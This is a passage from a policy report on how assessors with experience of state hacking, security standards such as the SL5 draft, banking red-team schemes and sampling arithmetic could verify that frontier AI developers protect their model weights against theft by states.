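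Another part of the report suggests that an assessor may not need to have attacked at state level. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable model weights. Red teamers had found one, which would have let any employee take weights off the company's servers undetected, and it had been logged in internal records. According to the researcher, both flaws went unfixed for months. This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't give the red teamers' background. If it is accurate, though, an assessor could have learned of a critical weakness by reading the company's records and asking whether it had been fixed.

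Some questions do depend on secrets. Spies can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. One published view is that these signals carry too little data for spies to steal model weights this way, though they might reveal an encryption key. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to take the weights directly under certain conditions, but they redact most of their reasons. An assessor who relied on published research would probably dismiss this risk, and could be wrong to do so.

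Having attacked for a state wouldn't guarantee that an assessor could answer that question either. An NSA engineer who has never broken into a network might know the answer, while an operator who left in 2018 might not. Harris and Harris are in effect describing an agency, which has current intelligence as well as experienced staff. A former operator at an audit firm brings only the experience, and secrecy duties limit what they can say about it. The argument for "yes" therefore supports involving government more than it supports hiring veterans.

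### Letting experts write the standard

Experienced people could instead write down what a developer must do and let others check whether it has done so. Building inspectors, for example, can measure a fire door without having studied how fires spread. If this approach works, the few people who understand top-tier attackers don't have to visit every developer.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying this for the top level of RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues published its draft standard in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps NIST's wording and adds stricter instructions or fills in details that NIST leaves to each organisation. For example, NIST's control on network boundaries allows outside connections through managed gateways, but the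 overlay bans all outside connections for an SL5 network.

A technical group of about 100 people worked on the project, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The group seems to have grown quickly, since the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, gives about 50 participants for the technical and executive groups together. Thiergart and colleagues thank Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, and senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the text. They don't say how many of the 100 had carried out attacks for a state.

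Many of the requirements are easy to check. Where two sites exchange data, the developer must install at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that hold protected systems. An ordinary auditor can confirm both without knowing which attacks the rules are meant to stop, because whoever wrote the rules has already worked that out.

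Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they haven't resolved. They list three main questions:

- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help
- whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt or manipulate a model
- whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state

An appendix lists more questions, such as how much data a developer should allow out of its most protected systems and whether suitable AI chips will be available in time. The draft lets a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities, and another question in the appendix is whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

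The draft contains little about outside checking. It uses controls from ten of the NIST catalogue's 20 families, but none from the family on assessment, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in). NIST's control against data theft requires tests of whether data can get out, but the overlay leaves the developer to decide how often to run them. Later versions may close these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect SL5 to also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

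A developer could comply with even a complete standard and still not be secure. The draft asks developers to test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that the security features work. Suppose a state has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and the developer tests 100 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes even one altered chip is about 10 percent. An auditor could confirm that the developer had complied, even though the developer had probably tested none of the altered chips. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, but the inspectors would have to recognise the alteration, which takes the kind of knowledge that the standard was meant to make unnecessary.

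*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that companies can improve their compliance scores without improving their defences. It draws on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and calls for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer security incidents. Counting incidents would be hard at SL5, because few developers will ever face a top-priority operation and one whose weights are stolen may never find out.

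A standard is probably still the best way to spread what a few experienced people know to every developer. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges on its web page that current best practice at frontier AI companies doesn't reach SL5, so the draft could improve security greatly even if nobody can prove it is sufficient. But the draft is a poor basis for telling the public that a developer would keep out a top-tier state, at least until capable attackers have tried to break into a network that meets it.

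### Combining different kinds of expertise

No one person has all the expertise that goes into a state operation, and an assessor is usually an organisation, so it may be more useful to ask whether its team covers the necessary jobs than whether it has attacked at state level. Network testers may never have attacked a machine-learning system, and machine-learning specialists may not know how states operate, so a strong team would probably combine both with former state operators.

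A former state operator on an assessment team might ask which administrators can reach the model's weights. An engineer who has trained large models would know that copies also sit on the machines used for evaluation, which the operator might not have thought of. An incident responder could then check whether the developer's logs would show someone copying the weights. The former operator would mainly help by deciding where to look, and the others could do much of the checking.

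Even Harris and Harris want a mix of expertise. They recommend that the NSA work with AI companies alongside private red teams, and that AI researchers and chip designers help with the problem of leaking signals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a team could work as an independent auditor. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about security as well as safety, with access to staff, governance records and the inner workings of models. They would need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and a firm that lacked some of it could subcontract the work or join a consortium. A consortium could therefore apparently qualify without anyone who had carried out attacks for a state.

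The paper also grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence their findings deserve. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

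An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer has the defences it claims to have, but those defences could still fail against a state. Whether they would depends on what the state can do, and better access to the developer doesn't reveal that.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to AI systems can make parts of a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. Automatic expiry would suit security findings, because one new connection to a supplier could invalidate the results of months of testing.

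Governments could supply the knowledge of attackers that private auditors lack. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published after its report introducing the security levels, compares four ways to improve developers' security. It examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government and industry.

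| Approach | Who would check the developer | Level of security RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Auditors and inspectors, plus independent government penetration testers | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | A third-party assessor | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | A third-party auditor, followed by a committee review | Medium-low |
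| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody by default, though developers could get wider access to government penetration testing | Low |

Only the enforced standards would require government penetration testing. Under self-regulation, a developer that expected to fail could decline it. The enforced standards' "high" rating rests largely on their legal authority and their coverage of every high-risk developer, so it isn't evidence that government testers find more than private ones. Mitch and colleagues also expect these standards to cost the industry the most.

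Gekker and colleagues argue that government red teams that draw on actual intelligence can produce higher-quality assessments than commercial ones. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI companies and governments. This conclusion doesn't obviously serve Irregular's commercial interests, but they disclose that the company could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations.

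Serving government staff have another advantage over former staff. They can use a secret method within the limits their agency sets and report the weakness it exposed, without telling the developer how the agency learned the method. The developer doesn't have to take their word that the weakness exists if it has watched them copy a test file from its most protected network.

Testers could also stay longer. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional tests. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site. Testers who worked on one developer for years could come closer to matching a state's patience than a team hired for six weeks. They might also get too friendly with the people they test, which is one reason the paper recommends rotating assessors.

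Government testers might hold back, however, because an agency would probably avoid using its best exploits against a private company whose staff could detect and record them. If the testers then failed to break in, that would show only that the developer could withstand the methods the agency was willing to risk.

Mixed teams can also fail for more ordinary reasons. One former operator among ten testers may be overruled on where to look, or the firm may have hired them mainly to mention them in its proposal.

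### Isolation, whatever the attacker knows

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think commercial products and today's best practices cannot defend internet-connected systems against states. If they are right, the obvious answer is to disconnect the model weights from the outside world. The attacker's skill might then hardly matter, and neither might the assessor's background.

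Thiergart and colleagues build their standard around this idea. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks that run only approved code. Because results have to leave an enclave, hardware would limit how much data could go out. The limit should make theft too slow to be practical, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and outgoing data is limited to 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take a little over three years. At one megabyte a second, it would take less than 12 days. An engineer who knows nothing about spying can check this arithmetic and, with more effort, test the hardware that enforces the limit.

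A low limit also restricts the developer's own use of its models. Models write in tokens, fragments of words that take up about four bytes each. Ten kilobytes a second is about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each. A company that used thousands of copies as automated researchers would want a much higher limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the work inside the enclave and sending out only the results, but they haven't set a figure.

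Insiders can get around the limit. The draft allows larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media, so some staff would handle complete copies of the weights and others would control the keys. A foreign intelligence service would try especially hard to recruit those people. Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, which would make theft by one employee harder. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited. Staff with legitimate access have also defeated isolation before, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.

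The limit also can't protect anything small. AI researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

Equipment may be compromised before it arrives. Isolation depends on chips, encryption devices and the data limiter working as their makers describe. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's supply of a small chip that manages servers and has privileged access to them. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final installation, which no AI developer can do. The SL5 draft's supplier checks and inspections make tampering harder but can't rule it out.

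RAND's scores are also a reason for caution, because reaching a disconnected network is one of the routes on which top-tier operations improve most. Isolating a network reduces how much an assessor needs to know about exploits, but not how much they need to know about recruiting insiders or tampering with equipment, on which published evidence is especially thin.

### What a failed break-in proves

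Suppose an assessor thinks, before any test, that there is a 10 percent chance a developer could resist an attack by a top-tier state. Testers then try to break in and fail. How much the assessor's confidence should rise depends on how often those testers would miss a real weakness.

If 10 of 100 developers like this one are resistant, the testers will fail to break into any of those 10. Testers who miss a real weakness 70 percent of the time will also fail against 63 of the other 90, so only 10 of their 73 failures, or about 14 percent, will involve a resistant developer. Better testers, who miss a real weakness 20 percent of the time, will fail against 18 of the other 90, so 10 of their 28 failures, or about 36 percent, will involve a resistant developer.

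If *p* is the starting probability and *m* is the chance of missing a real weakness, the probability after a failed break-in is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*). The table starts from 10 percent and treats the tests as independent.

| Chance of missing a real weakness | After one failed break-in | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 14 percent | 18 percent | 24 percent |
| 20 percent | 36 percent | 74 percent | 93 percent |
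| 5 percent | 69 percent | 98 percent | 99.9 percent |

Skilled testers make a big difference, but even if testers who miss only 20 percent of real weaknesses fail to break in once, the developer is still more likely to be vulnerable than not. For a single failed test to raise the probability that the developer is secure from 10 to 90 percent, the testers could miss a real weakness only about 1 percent of the time. The result also depends on the starting probability. An assessor who began at 50 percent would end at 59 percent with the weaker testers and 83 percent with the better ones.

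A successful break-in shows that the developer was vulnerable, regardless of who the testers were or where they learned to do it. An assessor with no state experience can therefore reliably fail a developer. State experience matters when the assessor wants to pass one, because a pass is only as reliable as the testers' ability to find what a state would find.

Nobody knows how often any real team would miss a weakness that a top-tier state could use, so the percentages here are assumptions. A developer could plant known weaknesses in its network and count how many a team found. But it couldn't plant one that only a state knows about, so the count would probably overstate the team's ability.

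Repeated tests are also rarely independent. A second team with the same training is likely to overlook the same things, and if it does, its failure to break in adds little evidence. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes this point about tests of AI models, where results depend heavily on who does the testing and a similarly composed team doesn't necessarily cover more ground. If the first team had no state experience, a second team should therefore include someone who has it.

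The rules of the test can matter as much as the testers' skill. Suppose a state could rob half of the 90 vulnerable developers only by bribing an employee or tampering with equipment, and the rules forbid both. Even the best testers will fail against those 45. If they miss 20 percent of the weaknesses they are allowed to look for, they will also fail against 9 of the other 45. Adding the 10 resistant developers makes 64 failed break-ins. A developer that the testers fail to break into therefore has only about a 16 percent chance of being resistant, barely more than the 14 percent for much weaker testers with no such restrictions.

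Gekker and colleagues want a specification for top-tier red-teaming that covers who is on the team, what resources it has and which attacks it may attempt. Until one exists, a developer that reports surviving a test should also publish what the testers were forbidden to try.

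## How can an assessor's experience be checked, and how far would the few experts go?

A developer that wants a former state operator on its assessment team has to find out whether the applicant is one. Secrecy agreements stop real veterans from describing their best work, so an impostor who is asked how they once got into a guarded network can also reply that they aren't allowed to say. An interviewer who has never done the work will also struggle to judge the answers they do get.

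A second veteran could run the interview, but the developer would then have to check that veteran too. The developer needs evidence it can test on its own, or evidence someone independent has already tested.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

An agency can confirm that someone worked there, and US military discharge papers list a person's training and job. The NSA reviews former employees' CVs before they send them out, but it checks for secrets, not exaggeration. Confirmation from a former employer rules out the crudest fraud, but it usually can't distinguish someone who spent years on hard operations from an operator who left soon after certifying.

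Agencies could disclose more about an assessor's experience without naming any targets. For example, a developer would learn more from a letter confirming the assessor's grade under the Pentagon's new pay scheme than from dates of employment.

Public vulnerability research is easier to verify, because the product's maker has usually confirmed each flaw by fixing it and crediting the finder. A long list of credits for phone or browser flaws is good evidence of skill at finding them. But researchers who sold to governments kept their best finds secret, and many operators never looked for flaws, so a lack of credits is little evidence of a lack of expertise. Recent credits are weaker evidence than old ones, because AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software.

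Competitions have a similar strength. At Pwn2Own the organisers watch the exploit work on a real product, so the developer doesn't need to understand it. But the winner is often a team, so the result may not show who did the hard part. Competitions also don't test concealment or targeting.

Certificates vary widely. In its *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, tells banks to check whether candidates had to carry out technical tasks in a lab or only answer multiple-choice questions, whether anyone supervised the exam, and whether the certificate expires. For some exams, the questions and answers are easy to find online. The ECB also treats the quality of a testing firm's own technical research as a good sign. It advises banks not to rely on certificates alone and to question the testers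 directly, which is sensible but again requires an interviewer who can judge the answers.

A company's accreditation is even weaker evidence about one person. CREST, an international accreditation body for security firms, doesn't require a company's staff to hold its qualifications, according to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*. CREST considers their skills, experience and any qualifications they have.

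### Planting flaws for the tester to find

A developer can also test applicants by building a copy of part of its network, hiding some flaws in it, and counting how many they find. This requires no reference from an agency, and nobody has to reveal a secret.

The number of planted flaws matters a great deal. The table covers three teams that would miss 70, 20 and 5 percent of them on average. Its figures apply when the flaws are equally hard to find and finding one doesn't help with the next.

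| Chance of missing each flaw | Finds at least 6 of 10 | Finds at least 9 of 10 | Finds at least 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 5 percent | Under 0.1 percent | Almost never |
| 20 percent | 97 percent | 38 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 91 percent | 96 percent |

A test with ten flaws is enough to weed out a weak team, but it can't reliably tell a good team from an excellent one, because the good team would still find nine or more in over a third of trials. A test with fifty flaws separates the two well. Telling them apart is worth the expense if a developer wants to claim that it could keep out a state, since a failed break-in by an excellent team is much stronger evidence for that claim than one by a good team.

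Planting fifty believable flaws takes a lot of work and knowledge of what state attackers look for. One public body could build the practice network once, change the flaws regularly and use it for every applicant. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate because it already builds simulated networks. It could also record how often defenders caught each applicant, which would test concealment as well as flaw-finding. If commercial testers and an AI model took the same trial, comparing their scores with the applicants' would show how much state experience adds, though only for flaws the designers had thought of.

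### How banking regulators choose testers

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers. Since 2014, British financial regulators have used CBEST, a scheme in which hired testers attack the live systems of important financial firms without most of the staff knowing. A threat-intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and writes the scenarios, and a testing provider carries them out.

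Both providers must be accredited, which depends partly on their staff. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, each provider must employ people who hold CREST qualifications designed for this work, and those people sign off every major activity. According to *CBEST Red Teaming*, a page from Pen Test Partners, which sells these tests, certified testers need 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience (seven years at 2,000 hours a year) and 4,000 hours of experience testing financial institutions.

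The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and wrote much of it into law in 2025. Under the EU's rules on financial firms' digital resilience, significant banks must have such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets minimum standards for the outside firms that banks hire for these tests, and TIBER-EU uses the same numbers.

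| Requirement | Testers | Threat-intelligence provider |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier assignments | 5 | 3 |
| Smallest team | A manager and two testers | A manager and one other person |
| Manager's experience in the field | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other members' experience | 2 years each | 2 years |
| Earlier assignments across the team | 5 | 3 |

The test team also needs a range of skills, including exploit development, physical break-ins and deceiving staff. Under TIBER-EU, a bank can't hire testers if the regulator's test manager decides they fall short. The EU rules call for a test manager and at least one alternate on each test, with enough skill to challenge what the testers propose. An AI regulator that copied this arrangement would need some scarce experts of its own.

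A team that only just met these standards would have nine years of experience among its three members, possibly all of it from commercial work. A former NSA operator who had just spent ten years inside foreign networks might not qualify, because the rules count years of "penetration testing and red team testing". The rules also favor experience that a bank can check, and a bank can't check most state experience because an agency like the NSA is unlikely to write a reference that describes an operation.

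In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the requirements, provided it takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records them. TIBER-EU also lets a test team consult additional specialists who need only a background check. A former operator could probably advise a team in that role.

CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for testing British government and critical infrastructure systems, relies on professional titles instead of a fixed number of years. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team leaders to hold at least the Principal title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other members need the Practitioner title, one level lower. Everyone also needs a government security clearance, which is evidence of trustworthiness but not of skill. CREST notes that title holders must also keep a technical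 certificate valid.

To join CHECK, a firm must also submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, which runs exams for testers. Once a firm has joined, the NCSC can ask for its reports and comment on them. An expert reading a report can tell whether its author looked in sensible places, but can't see everything the author missed.

### Do these tests reach the strongest states?

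The tests do find weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) counts 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, an average of 36 per test. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The total includes small steps as well, so it isn't a count of serious weaknesses.

Highly capable state actors were among the attackers the testers imitated most often, but the testers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. This is realistic, since state agencies also prefer easy routes, but the testers may seldom have had to do anything difficult. Their success against these banks is therefore weak evidence that they could get into an AI developer that had already fixed basic weaknesses.

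The ECB wants testers who can "mimic a nation state actor", but the tests require far less time and staff than a state would use. The Commission recommends at least 12 weeks of active testing, so the smallest permitted team, of three people, would spend 36 person-weeks. By RAND's workforce figures, a criminal syndicate (OC3) would spend about 130 person-weeks over three months, and a leading state's ordinary operation (OC4) would spend 5,200 over a year.

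Testers do get help that makes up for some of this. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences beyond it. The threat-intelligence team also adds several weeks of preparation.

The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and aren't bound by the testers' legal and ethical limits. Some scenarios, including physical attacks, may fall outside a CBEST test. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who calls the tests "limited point in time assessments". The banking schemes are good models for choosing and supervising competent commercial testers. An AI developer that passed such a test would have shown that it could resist a capable team for a few months, which is well short of SL5.

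### Twelve tests a year

Suppose 300 people have enough experience of state intrusion, in line with the estimate of a few hundred Americans. Most of them work for governments or for companies that need them every day, so assume that 5 percent are free to assess AI developers. That leaves 15 people, or three teams of five. If a test takes three months, each team can do four a year, for a total of 12.

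The 5 percent is a guess, and the number of teams and tests depends heavily on it. At 2 percent there would be six people, enough for one team and four tests a year. At 10 percent there would be six teams and 24 tests a year.

Three months may also be too short. The Bank of England says a whole CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average, although the testers aren't busy for all of it. The next table keeps the three teams and changes only how long each test occupies them.

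| Work that occupies the team | Time per test | Tests a year by three teams |
|---|---|---|
| The short test assumed above | 3 months | 12 |
| CBEST's testing phase | About 14 weeks | 11 |
| CBEST's intelligence and testing phases | About 24 weeks | 6 |
| An entire CBEST project, at the faster end | 9 months | 4 |

If ten frontier developers each wanted one test a year, twelve tests a year would cover them and leave two for checking that developers had fixed what the testers found. If each test took nine months, a developer would get one only every two and a half years. That is close to the EU's three-year interval for banks, but an AI developer's systems probably change much more in that time than a bank's do.

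New laws will add to the demand for assessors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

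However, these audits may need few people with experience of state hacking. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on developers' safety frameworks. A framework must cover cybersecurity, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but that doesn't oblige a developer to withstand an attack by a state. If a developer promises protection at about SL2, an ordinary security auditor can check it. The auditor would need someone who knows state operations mainly when a developer claims it can stop them. This could discourage ambitious claims, since modest ones are cheaper to audit.

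Conflicts of interest shrink the supply of assessors further. TIBER-EU bars a firm from testing a bank if its other work for that bank creates a conflict. Under a similar rule, a former operator who joined one developer's security team couldn't assess that developer, and rival developers probably wouldn't let them in either. If developers hired five of the 15 free experts as defenders, only enough would remain for two of the three teams. Those five might still do more good as defenders, because they could fix what they find.

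Banking offers only indirect evidence on whether testers are scarce. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reported in 2025 that 16 firms had CBEST accreditation, more than ten years after the scheme began. That may be plenty for a scheme that reported on 13 tests that year. The EU's exception for banks that can't find qualified suppliers shows that officials expected occasional shortages, but it doesn't show that shortages are common.

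The small supply of experts also makes it hard to bring in new testers. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, because different testers use different methods. A developer that had a test every year and rotated among only three teams would see the first team again in the fourth year. Changing teams might also add little if all three had trained at the same agency.

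### Making a few experts go further

The simplest way to get more tests from 15 experts is to spread them across more teams instead of putting five on each. With one expert on each team and commercial testers in the other places, there would be 15 teams and up to 60 three-month tests a year. With two on each team, there would be only seven teams and 28 tests, but the experts could check each other's judgement.

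Experts can also help without joining a test. The table compares how much expert time each option might take per developer. The figure for attack scenarios is based on the EU's smallest threat-intelligence team and its typical four weeks of work. The last two rows are guesses.

| Use of the experts | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a full test | Five people for 13 weeks | 65 |
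| Writing attack scenarios | Two people for four weeks | 8 |
| Reviewing the design | Two people for three weeks | 6 |
| Checking a sample of other testers' work | One person for two weeks | 2 |

Fifteen people have 780 person-weeks in a year, ignoring holidays. Doing all three of the lighter jobs for ten developers would take 160 of them, or about a fifth. That would leave 620, enough for nine full tests, so nine of the ten developers could have both a design review and a full test by experts in the same year.

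A design review is probably the best use of the experts' time, especially before the developer has built anything. The experts read the plans, ask who can reach the weights and look for arrangements that would make theft easy. At Trenchant, for example, a reviewer could have questioned Williams's access to both the exploits and the activity logs. Such a change is easy to make on paper but may take months in a finished data centre. But a network rarely matches its plans exactly, and a design review wouldn't have caught the configuration mistake that left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet.

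Experts can write attack scenarios for other people to carry out, a division of work similar to the one CBEST already uses. A former operator might describe how a state would go through a small supplier to reach an administrator, then leave commercial testers to try it. Secrecy is less of an obstacle if the scenario draws on published cases. An intelligence agency could also write one set of scenarios for the whole industry, using secret knowledge without explaining it. The EU already lets threat-intelligence providers start from a regulator's general overview of threats to the financial sector.

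The commercial testers may be unable to carry out every step, because they lack a state's exploits and can't bribe anyone. The developer can then give them a leg-up, as banks do, by starting them where a successful bribe or exploit would have put them, for instance on an administrator's laptop. The Bank of England suggests using real user profiles and live devices to simulate malicious insiders. A test that starts this far in can show whether the inner defences hold, but someone with state experience would still have to judge how hard it would be for a state to get there.

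Checking samples of an assessor's work takes the least time. The NCSC's reviews of CHECK reports are one model. They seem to be thorough, since *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025) warns testers to expect frequent, detailed reviews. An expert could go further and repeat part of a test.

Suppose commercial testers have cleared 200 of a developer's systems, and an expert retests 20 chosen at random. If the testers missed a serious weakness in ten of the 200, the expert has about a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If they missed only one, the chance is 10 percent. Random sampling can therefore catch careless testers, but it will probably miss a single gap, which might be all a state needs. The expert would do better to choose some of the 20 by judgement, starting with the systems that can reach the weights.
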